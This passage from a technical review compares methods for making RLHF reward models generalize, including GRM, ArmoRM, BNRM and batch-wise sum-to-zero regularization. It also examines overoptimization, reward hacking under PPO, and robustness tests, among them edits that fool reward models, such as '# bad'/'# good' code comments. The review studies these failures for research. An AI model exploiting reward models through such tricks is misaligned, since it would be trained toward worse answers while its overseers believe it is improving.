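The results are clearer with larger training sets. Increasing the data fiftyfold improved the frozen model by only 1.6 points on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, so a shortage of comparisons was not limiting it. For many pairs, the head could not identify the better response from the base model's final hidden state. The tuned model kept improving, and at 400,000 pairs it was seven points ahead of the frozen model on HHH-Alignment. Kumar and colleagues' case for freezing depends on good pretrained features. This 2-billion-parameter model's features were apparently not good enough for judging general chat, and the benefit of adapting them outweighed any distortion.

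Two details make the comparison less direct than it looks. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues tuned the network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This limits how much the network can change, so unrestricted tuning might distort the features more. They also did not include head-first training, the remedy that worked best on images, among their baselines.

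### A frozen network that had already learned preferences

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model, ArmoRM, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They froze the network throughout their own training, yet ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, almost level with a 340-billion-parameter model at 89.3. This seems to contradict the poor results for frozen networks.

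They built it in two stages:

1. They trained a linear layer to predict 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness and correctness, from the last token's hidden state. Because the network was frozen, they could save the hidden states once and fit this layer on an ordinary processor.
2. They trained a small gating network to choose how much each rating should count. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a math problem. This stage used the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets.

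However, Wang, Xiong and colleagues took the frozen network from a finished Bradley-Terry reward model, which scored 83.6 on the same benchmark, rather than from the original Llama 3. Earlier training had already adapted its hidden states to human preferences and may have distorted them. ArmoRM therefore shows how much a better head can extract from tuned features, but it provides little evidence about untouched pretrained ones. ArmoRM also used detailed ratings, more data and a correction for verbosity, so the improvement can't be attributed to freezing alone.

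This also weakens Razin and colleagues' use of frozen reward models to defend their fixed-state assumption. If a frozen network was already trained on preferences, its success suggests that its final hidden states are useful but does not show that pretraining alone produced them.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) tries to get the benefit of tuning without losing the pretrained features. Yang and colleagues keep the base model's original output layer, which predicts words, and add a reward head beside it. Both read the same hidden states. During preference training, the reward head learns to rank responses while the word-predicting head continues to learn to generate text. The combined loss is

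L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss and L_text is a regularizer, an added loss that limits how the hidden states can change. By default, α is 0.01 and the reward head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Yang and colleagues found that an α of 0.001 worked better for a simpler linear head. The method needs no extra data and trains only one reward model, whereas an ensemble requires several.

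L_text has three versions. In the formulas below, π is the language model formed by the shared network and the word-predicting head, π₀ is the original base model, and β is 0.1. y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one.

- The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) version makes the chosen response more probable: −log σ(β log π(y₁ | x)).
- The DPO version uses the loss behind implicit reward models: −log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]).
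- The reference-free DPO version drops π₀ to save memory: −log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x)]).

Even at a weight of α = 0.01, the text loss has a substantial influence because it adds up over every token in the response. If a chosen response has 200 tokens and the model's loss is 1 nat on each, then log π is −200, the SFT term is about 20, and its weighted contribution is 0.2. By comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with equal scores is 0.69. At α = 0.1, the text loss would contribute about 2, well above the reward loss. In Yang and colleagues' tests, α values of 0 and 0.1 both gave worse results on unfamiliar data than values in between.

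### The adversarial derivation

Yang and colleagues derive these losses from a contest between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it.

1. The reward model minimizes L_reward + γ max J(π). Here J is the average reward that a policy π obtains, minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model. The objective penalizes a reward model that lets a nearby policy collect very high scores.
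2. The best policy against a given reward r has a known formula: π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log (π*/π₀) + β log Z(x).
3. They substitute this expression into a share α of the Bradley-Terry loss. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses, and what remains is the DPO loss.
4. The adversarial term becomes a loss on the log probability of responses from a reference distribution whose average reward is zero. If the chosen responses serve as that distribution, this is an SFT loss.
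5. In the formula, r fully determines π*. GRM replaces π* with a separate word-predicting head, which is connected to the reward only through the shared hidden states.

The last step drops the exact connection between the reward and the opposing policy. The derivation gives a reason to try these losses, but it does not prove that GRM resists an adversarial policy.

A further experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this reading. They tried a simplified objective that directly encouraged high rewards for chosen responses and used no word-predicting head. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 70.0% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for the ordinary reward model and 78.7% for GRM. The large gain appeared only when the model also trained on generating text. However, the experiment did not fully test the adversarial objective, because the simplification left out Z(x), which takes a lot of computation.

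### Accuracy on new comparisons

The following results are again for Gemma-2B-it. Each cell gives accuracy after training on 40,000 pairs and then on 400,000.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback, held out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% / 72.1% | 70.3% / 73.4% | 69.1% / 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% / 72.8% | 72.2% / 76.8% | 71.1% / 73.7% |
| GRM with DPO | 70.2% / 73.8% | 71.6% / 79.2% | 71.3% / 73.4% |
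| GRM with reference-free DPO | 71.4% / 73.9% | 76.6% / 79.7% | 72.1% / 73.0% |
| GRM with SFT | 71.5% / 73.2% | 78.7% / 79.8% | 73.0% / 73.4% |

GRM with SFT improves most on HHH-Alignment, by 8.4 points with the smaller training set and 6.4 with the larger one. GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beats the standard model trained on ten times as many on both unfamiliar test sets. The choice of regularizer matters with the smaller set but hardly at all with the larger one. At 8,000 pairs, GRM also avoids the drop seen earlier, scoring 71.9% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 68.8% for the frozen model and 65.1% for the tuned one.

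The standard models in this comparison have linear heads and the GRM models have nonlinear ones, so some of the gain could come from the head. The head is unlikely to be the main cause, because the result is poor at α = 0, where the text loss is removed. The RewardBench results also compare the two heads directly. The GRM scores below use the SFT regularizer.

| Base model | Training pairs | Standard | Ensemble of three | GRM, nonlinear head | GRM, linear head |
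|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 79.5 |

The 10-point gain for Mistral at 40,000 pairs comes mostly from the reasoning section, where the linear GRM scored 82.5 and the standard model 57.9. Scores on that section are unstable. With the same base model and data, a version trained to produce a larger score gap scored 43.6, while one trained with label smoothing, which softens the training labels, scored 79.7. A single run's score on this section is therefore a poor basis for judging a method. The gains at 400,000 pairs are smaller and probably a better guide.

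Yang and colleagues also used their regularizer to train every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one of the largest public preference datasets. An existing reward model was trained from the same base on the same data without the regularizer, and ArmoRM's frozen network came from that model. The three models can therefore be compared on RewardBench's four main sections.

| Model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
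|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| GRM | 87.0 | 98.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

Both methods improve everything except ordinary chat, where the standard model was already almost perfect. ArmoRM gains more but also used more data. Since it starts from the standard model's features, its score suggests those features already contained much of the information the standard head failed to use. A low score after tuning can therefore result from a poor head as well as distorted features.

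### Best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and wrong labels

To test how well GRM selects responses, Yang and colleagues labeled 20,000 pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained proxy reward models on these labels and used each proxy to choose among up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. With proxies based on Mistral 7B, the average gold score of the responses selected using GRM rose from zero to about 1.5. With the standard model, it reached about 0.5 and declined once the KL divergence passed 4 nats.

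They then trained a Gemma-2B-it policy against the same proxies with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They set the usual KL penalty to zero, so only the reward model's quality kept the policy from drifting. With the standard proxies, the gold score began to fall early while the proxy score kept rising, whereas both scores rose with GRM. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts. When the proxies used Gemma, it preferred the policy trained with GRM on 68 prompts and the one trained with the standard proxy on 27. When they used Mistral, the counts were 73 and 21. One policy trained against the lowest score from an ensemble ended up repeating the same word.

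A third set of tests reversed 25% of the training labels at random. Most of the other proxies showed worse overoptimization than before, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline much afterward. The SFT regularizer may help here because a wrongly labeled response is usually still fluent and relevant, so training the model to generate it does less harm than training the model to rank it first. But random reversals are a mild form of noise. Human annotators make systematic errors, such as favoring confident answers, and training the model to generate the favored answers could reinforce those errors.

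These experiments all measure quality with another model. The gold reward model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the prompts, so the results are better evidence of resistance to overoptimization on familiar prompts than on new subjects.

### Does GRM work by preserving features?

Yang and colleagues credit GRM's gains partly to its text loss, which keeps the hidden states useful for generating text and so limits how much preference training can distort them. They also tested replacing the preference responses in this loss with an equal amount of general pretraining text from web pages, scientific papers and books. If preserving general features were the whole explanation, this text should work about as well as the responses.

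| Source of text for the regularizer | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 69.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Pretraining text | 74.5% | 72.9% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Chosen responses | 78.7% | 73.0% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 40,000 pairs, pretraining text produced half of the gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. With 400,000 pairs, pretraining text and the chosen responses performed about equally well. Pretraining text therefore accounts for most of the improvement in this table, which supports the preservation explanation. The chosen responses may have a second benefit on HHH-Alignment, because learning to generate good answers could teach the network features that also help it judge them. But the 4.2-point difference there is only eight or nine comparisons, so the evidence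 for a second cause is about as weak as the evidence for distortion at 8,000 pairs.

The results with the other regularizers don't settle why GRM works. Both DPO losses depend on how probable the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so a model could make both responses much less probable by the same factor without increasing either loss. If GRM worked only by keeping the model good at generating text, SFT should be clearly better than both DPO versions. With 40,000 pairs, the ordinary DPO version does much worse than SFT, but the reference-free version comes within about two points of it. Measuring how far the hidden states move with and without the text loss, as Kumar and colleagues did for images, would be a more direct test.

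Preservation has limits even when it works. GRM's text loss does not select what to preserve, and the base model's values persist along with its useful features. The loss also adds no information about which part of a response made it better, because its target for each token is the next word, not a measure of quality. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) criticizes GRM and similar methods on this point, arguing that one preference label for a whole response is too sparse a signal.

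### An outside test with a newer base model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares GRM with the method it proposes, BNRM. Its figures for the standard model and GRM on Gemma-2B-it are identical to those Yang and colleagues published, so they do not count as a replication. Its results for a newer base model, Gemma-2-2B-it, are more informative.

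| Training pairs | Test set | Standard | GRM with SFT | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 84.2% | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 73.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| 40,000 | RewardBench | 75.7% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 86.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 75.2% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| 400,000 | RewardBench | 77.5% | 77.7% | 79.5% |

GRM still helps in every row, but its gain on HHH-Alignment at 40,000 pairs has shrunk from 8.4 points to 1.3. Changing the base model alone raised the standard reward model from 70.3% to 84.2% on that test, well above what GRM achieved with the older model. Better pretrained features may leave less for the regularizer to improve. The smaller gain may also reflect less careful tuning, since Duan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

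On RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are often longer or better formatted than the right ones, GRM gave no improvement. After training the older Gemma model on 40,000 pairs, Duan and colleagues measured 57.3% accuracy for the standard model and 57.1% for GRM. On the hardest comparisons, GRM was slightly worse, at 32.0% against 33.6%. This makes sense if GRM preserves features, because the hidden states also encode length and formatting, and preserving those features doesn't stop the reward head from relying on them.

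BNRM restricts the head instead. It converts the hidden state into a set of factors that can be zero or positive but never negative, and multiplies each by a non-negative weight that is the same for all texts:

r(x, y) = θ(x, y) · Φ

Here θ holds the strength of each factor in one response, and Φ holds each factor's general importance. The method represents both as probability distributions, and a penalty keeps these close to priors that favor values near zero. Most factors should therefore be inactive for any one response, and factors that do not help across the dataset should get almost no weight. With the older Gemma model and 40,000 pairs, BNRM reached 83.6% on HHH-Alignment and 60.4% on RM-Bench.

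Duan and colleagues also combined the two methods by adding GRM's text loss to BNRM. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.4% on HHH-Alignment and barely changed on MT-Bench, from 75.2% to 75.1%. If GRM and BNRM fixed separate problems, their gains should add up at least partly. So limiting what the head can use seems to achieve much of what GRM does, without requiring the network to still generate text.

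### Constraining hidden-state length and score size

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden-state vectors vary too widely. They call this the main source of over-optimization, by which they mean that a reward model keeps improving on familiar data while its accuracy on unseen data fails to keep up. This is different from a policy exploiting a reward model.

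Apart from the constant b, a linear head's score is the length of the weight vector w times the length of the hidden state h times the cosine of the angle between them. Since a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, training can keep reducing the loss by lengthening the hidden states without making their directions any more informative. An unseen text with an unusually long hidden state vector can then get an extreme score that has little to do with its quality.

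Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), penalizes the model when the scores in a training batch do not add up to zero. Overall, this discourages unusually large scores, which are especially dangerous in reinforcement learning because the policy searches for high scores. A score of 50 and one of −50 can cancel within a batch, but batches change at random, so large scores are unlikely to cancel in every one.

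Hong and colleagues tested BSR on known and new prompts, each with responses from known and new language models, and report better robustness in all four combinations. With 8-billion-parameter models, BSR added more than 5% on RM-Bench. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model shortened responses by 40% and raised the win rate by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges answers to instructions. GRM, by contrast, showed no gain on RM-Bench, although the two experiments used different base models and data.

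A similar penalty was less useful in *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text. The penalty for each pair is (r₁ + r₂)², where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Scores of 2.5 and 1.5 incur a penalty of 16, while 0.5 and −0.5 incur none, even though the gap is the same. The penalty therefore controls the level of the scores but can leave their ranking unchanged. *BaseReward* tested weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its final setup. This does not refute BSR, because the data differ and the penalty applies to each pair separately, but it is a reason not to expect every method of centering scores to improve generalization.

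Another approach leaves the network unchanged after preference training. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, add a small model that represents a range of plausible rewards for a response and uses it to refine the original score. They filter out training pairs whose labels conflict with the existing reward model, and report that the method improves results on safety tasks by up to 5.97% and delays reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Like ArmoRM's new head, the refinement can make better use of the features that remain after preference training, but it cannot restore those that the training destroyed.

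## How accuracy changes with new prompts, domains and wording

LeVine and colleagues used a translation experiment to make an early measurement of how much accuracy a reward model loses when only the prompt or only the response is unfamiliar. They tested a public reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, on human comparisons of English summaries. The prompt is the text to summarize and the response is the summary.

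| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, here the sigmoid of the score gap, matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident about each of 100 pairs ranks about 80 of them correctly. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of pairs, sorted by confidence.

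Accuracy and calibration were both worse with new responses than with new prompts. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and worsened calibration, while translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and slightly improved calibration.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to control the size of the shift. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the responses were close to nonsense. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words, which is in the overconfident range. A policy in training moves gradually away from responses familiar to the reward model, so it may pass through this range first.

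Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. One possible reason is that both responses share the prompt, so some of its effect on their scores cancels out. Another is that the model judges summaries partly by how well they read, without checking them against the source text. If so, its stability under new prompts is a weakness, because it comes partly from ignoring the prompt.

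The same study tested whether the scores could be used to detect unfamiliar input. It used the quantity −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores. This distinguished an ordinary pair from a fully translated one 77% of the time, and from one with only the prompt translated 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the absolute level of the scores, which probably limits any detector of this kind.

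### New domains

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tests reward models built on LLaMA, an early family of open models from Meta, on 69 shifts. The models did well even when the task changed completely, partly because they tended to score text higher when it had low perplexity, meaning it was predictable to a language model. This tendency helps in any domain where better answers are also more predictable. It helps less when the instructions call for something unusual, and the models often failed on prompts that offered $100 or a free personal trainer for answering incorrectly. Several techniques that used the models' internal representations more directly did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still scored near or below chance on 6 of 15 shifts.

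*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares an explicit reward model with a generative one, which writes an assessment of the responses and scores each one in text. Both started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and were trained on the same 43,201 examples of chat, mathematics, science, code and safety. The table also includes the base model, prompted to judge responses without preference training. Results on held-out data are in Kendall's τ, the share of pairs a model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Without ties, a τ of 0.67 means the model ranks about 84% of pairs correctly.

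| Model | Held-out data (τ) | Held-out mathematics (τ) | RM-Bench | RM-Bench mathematics | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.67 | 0.61 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 65.8% |
| Generative | 0.59 | 0.54 | 81.3% | 90.9% | 64.0% |
| Base model, prompted | 0.50 | 0.40 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 67.2% |

The explicit model is clearly best on familiar data, yet on both outside test sets it does worse than the base model it started from. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that explicit models generalize poorly, but the results support a narrower conclusion. On PPE, the explicit model is still slightly ahead of the trained generative one. On RM-Bench, nearly all of its deficit comes from mathematics, where it trails by 20 points, compared with 3 in chat and 1 in code, and it leads by 2 points in safety.

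The test problems and solutions came from a new source, but mathematics also made up 35% of the training data. In Razin and colleagues' tests, by contrast, explicit reward models trained only on chat fell to about chance accuracy on mathematics.

The generative model can work through a solution before scoring it and receives the competing responses together, whereas an explicit model scores each response separately in a single pass. Lee and colleagues also trained a combined model, in which a generator writes an assessment and a reward head then scores the responses using hidden states computed from the responses and the assessment. It scored 90.9% on RM-Bench mathematics and 72.1% on PPE. A reward head can therefore do well on unfamiliar solutions when the hidden state includes the results of checking them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 20-point gap in mathematics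 is more reliable than the differences of one or two points.

### New wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to RewardBench and retested ten leading reward models, seven explicit and three generative. Each edit is meant to preserve the meaning, or at least not change which response is better. The table gives accuracy before and after some of the edits for three explicit models and one generative model (last column).

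| Edit | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| A letter missing from 30% of words | 91 → 88 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 72 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Prompt in a simple letter code | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 79 → 60 | 95 → 86 |
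| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Misleading comments (code) | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

Added quotation marks, extra spaces and stray web addresses make little difference to accuracy, and typing errors usually lower it by a few points. Paraphrasing reduces it by 8 to 16 points for these models, compared with 6.5 points for Razin and colleagues' explicit models. Replacing letters with look-alikes changes the tokens but not what a human reader sees, and it brings some models close to chance.

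The letter code changes only the prompt, yet the explicit models lose 19 to 25 points of accuracy, so these newer models rely on the prompt more than the summary model did. The two GRM models were not especially robust despite their text loss, and the larger one fell from 92% to 28% on encoded prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model also lost accuracy under most of the edits in the table, so size did not solve the problem either.

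Some of the lost accuracy may have come from differences in format or style rather than in the quality of the responses. In all of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can rank these pairs correctly from the format alone, and swapping the formats removes that advantage. Paraphrasing may also remove useful style cues in chat, because the two original responses often came from different language models, whereas Llama 3 70B paraphrased both, giving them a more uniform style. A drop after paraphrasing can therefore mean that the reward model scores the same meaning differently when the wording changes, or that it had been relying on differences in style.

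The code edits are designed to mislead the reward models. The comments put "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. They don't change what either program does, but they make most of the models prefer the wrong program. The explicit reward model with the highest original accuracy loses first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

### Training on paraphrases

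To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues penalize it for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. They train on HelpSteer2, a set of rated conversations, and minimize

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of y by Llama 3 70B, and α is 10. The first term teaches the model to predict the rating and takes the place of the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the regularizer. The table compares this model with one trained without the second term, on the original RewardBench pairs and on the edited ones.

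| RewardBench section | Standard, original → edited | Regularized, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Regularization shrinks the drop in accuracy between original and edited hard chat pairs from 16.6 points to 8.7, which Wu and colleagues describe as roughly half. However, 4.2 points of that reduction come from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and 3.6 come from higher accuracy on the edited pairs. Accuracy on edited pairs rises by similar amounts in chat and reasoning. In safety, the regularized model is less accurate on both original and edited pairs, so its smaller drop is not a benefit.

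Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same ratings helped less than the regularizer did. A model trained this way reached 80.8% in chat and 67.0% in reasoning on the edited pairs. The regularizer's advantage therefore comes from the explicit penalty as well as the extra text.

The regularizer also helps with edits that were not used in training. In hard chat, it barely changes the drop in accuracy caused by paraphrasing (6.6 points to 6.4), but it reduces the average drop for the other edits from 17.1 points to 8.9. It may work more by discouraging the model from using fine surface details in general than by teaching it to recognize equivalent sentences.

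Responses that the regularized model selected in best-of-n sampling with 64 responses, and those from a policy trained on its selections, won up to 59% of comparisons against the standard model's equivalents. Llama 3 70B judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so human judges would provide a more independent check.

### New languages

A reward model can score responses in languages absent from its preference data if the base model represents those languages well. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found that a reward model trained in one language could improve summaries and dialog in another language, sometimes more than a reward model trained in that language.

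In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this with newer base models. They combined five English preference datasets into about 86,000 comparisons, machine-translated these into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained one reward model per language. They tested each model on translated versions of RewardBench. In the table, "same" means the training and test languages match.

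| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, same | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Qwen2.5 3B, same | Qwen2.5 3B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The reward models trained on English score highest in every row, but their accuracy still drops a lot in a new language. On the original English test, they score 90.0% with Llama and 86.8% with Qwen. Translating the test may cause part of the drop, since GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge also falls from 86.7% in English to 72.1% in Chinese.

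The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On the Chinese test, the English-trained Llama model beats the Chinese-trained one by 27 points in reasoning but trails it by 14 in chat, where it scores only 54.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base, the English-trained model's lead shrinks to 0.9 points in Italian and 0.6 in Korean, and it trails the Spanish-trained model by 0.9 in Spanish. English preference data is therefore a reasonable substitute for translated data, but these results do not establish that it is generally better.

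Hong and colleagues attribute the English models' lead to smaller changes in the hidden states during preference training. They take one passage in five languages, stack the five final hidden states into a matrix, and divide its largest singular value by the sum of all five. This ratio is 1 if the five vectors are identical and 0.2 if they are orthogonal and equally long. Training on English keeps the ratio closest to the base model's, while training on Korean raises it most, making the five hidden states more alike. Both the changes in the ratio and the average benefit of training on English are larger in Llama than in Qwen.

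This fits the idea that fine-tuning can damage pretrained features, but two problems weaken it as evidence. Only the English model trained on original text, so errors in the machine translations could explain both the larger changes and the lower accuracy. The meaning of a higher ratio is also ambiguous. It could be a good sign, because similar hidden states for a passage and its translation help a preference carry over between languages. Making passages with different meanings more alike would be harmful, but the ratio does not measure this because all five texts have the same content.

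The advantage also carried over to training a policy. Hong and colleagues used the reward models to label a 7-billion-parameter model's responses, then trained the model on those labels with DPO. Labels from the English reward model worked better than those from the target-language model in three of the four languages and equally well in Chinese.

### New preferences

In the tests so far, one response is better for everyone. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether reward models can follow a preference that varies between users and that the prompt makes clear. They built 1,097 test items in four steps:

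1. They selected prompts about chat, writing, reasoning and safety from existing datasets.
2. Seven language models wrote four responses to each prompt in different styles. A style has one of five levels for each of five properties: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two styles for the same prompt differ by at least eight levels in total.
3. A language model read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, so that only that response would fit. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.
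4. Language models paraphrased each new prompt twice, giving 12 prompts per item.

Pairwise accuracy treats the fitting response as the chosen one, while best-of-4 accuracy requires it to rank above the other three. Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which the four responses keep the same order across all three wordings of a prompt. The large models in the table are general language models prompted to judge, either by ranking all four responses at once or by scoring each separately.

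| Model | Pairwise | Best-of-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, explicit | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verifier | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, separate scores | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, separate scores | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

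A model that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs, 25% on best-of-4 and 100% on consistency. This baseline helps distinguish models that use the prompt from models that rank responses the same way regardless of it. The explicit Skywork model scores well above the baseline but still chooses the wrong response about half the time on best-of-4. An implicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family is not far above the baseline, with 55.4% on pairs and 31.1% on best-of-4. The explicit model from the same family scores 62.7% and 39.3%, and is more consistent.

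Greater size only partly helps the prompted models. Ranking with Qwen3-235B is 3 points more accurate on pairs than the best 7-billion-parameter generative model, but only matches an explicit model about one-thirtieth its size. When ranking all four responses, a 7-billion-parameter model is consistent 1.6% of the time and the larger model 16%, which is still low. When models score each response separately, Zhou and Li find no improvement in consistency with size. The large models had no reward head, so the comparison mixes size with training method and does not show how a 235-billion-parameter explicit model would perform.

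Two details of the scoring make some models look worse than they are. The consistency measure requires the same order for all four responses, although each prompt determines only which one should come first. A model can therefore pick the right response every time and still count as inconsistent. Pairwise accuracy counts ties as errors, which lowers the accuracy of models that score each response separately on a coarse scale. This may explain why one of them scores 43.8%, below chance.

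The prompts and responses are also synthetic and in English. Language models checked most of the material, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of the items. However, the correct answers reflect how well a response matches a constructed prompt, and real users might judge that match differently.

### Benchmark scores and truly unseen prompts

Many of these results depend on public test sets whose prompts are not new. Malik and colleagues compared eight earlier benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, and by their count only the human-vote part of PPE uses unseen prompts. The others, including RewardBench and RM-Bench, reuse existing prompts, often from tests of language models. If a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well a policy will do on those same tests, the shared prompts may account for some of the agreement. The base model may also have seen the problems and their solutions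 during pretraining, which would make correct answers easier to recognize than for new problems.

Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly unpublished, than on RewardBench. The drop reflects more than contamination, because the new tasks are harder and the correct response usually has to beat three others instead of one. If a model ranks 95% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it ranks the correct response above all three others only 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. The format alone could therefore account for about 9 of the 20 points.

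Accuracy varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scores 91.7% when the wrong answers are off topic, but 37.5% when the prompt sets an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". As in the results on varying preferences, reward models usually recognize an on-topic answer but often miss the specific requirement that makes one good answer better than another.

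Overlap between the models that wrote the responses can also raise scores. In Hong and colleagues' data, 60,000 of the original 108,000 comparisons used responses from Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, labeled by ArmoRM. Their 3-billion-parameter English model scored 90.0% on RewardBench, close to ArmoRM's 90.4%. This may reflect a small model's ability to learn ArmoRM's judgments more than independent skill on new prompts. RM-Bench and PPE reduce a related problem by taking all the responses to a prompt from one language model, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognizing responses from the stronger model.

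Even a reward model's score on new prompts may not predict how useful it will be in training. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can give much worse results when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score is not always the best choice for a particular policy.

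## Why reward models pick up length and formatting

A reward model learns to rely on a spurious cue such as length when the cue correlates with chosen responses in the training data and is easy to read from the hidden states. A linear head cannot use a cue that the hidden states don't encode, and using one that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses does little to reduce the training loss.

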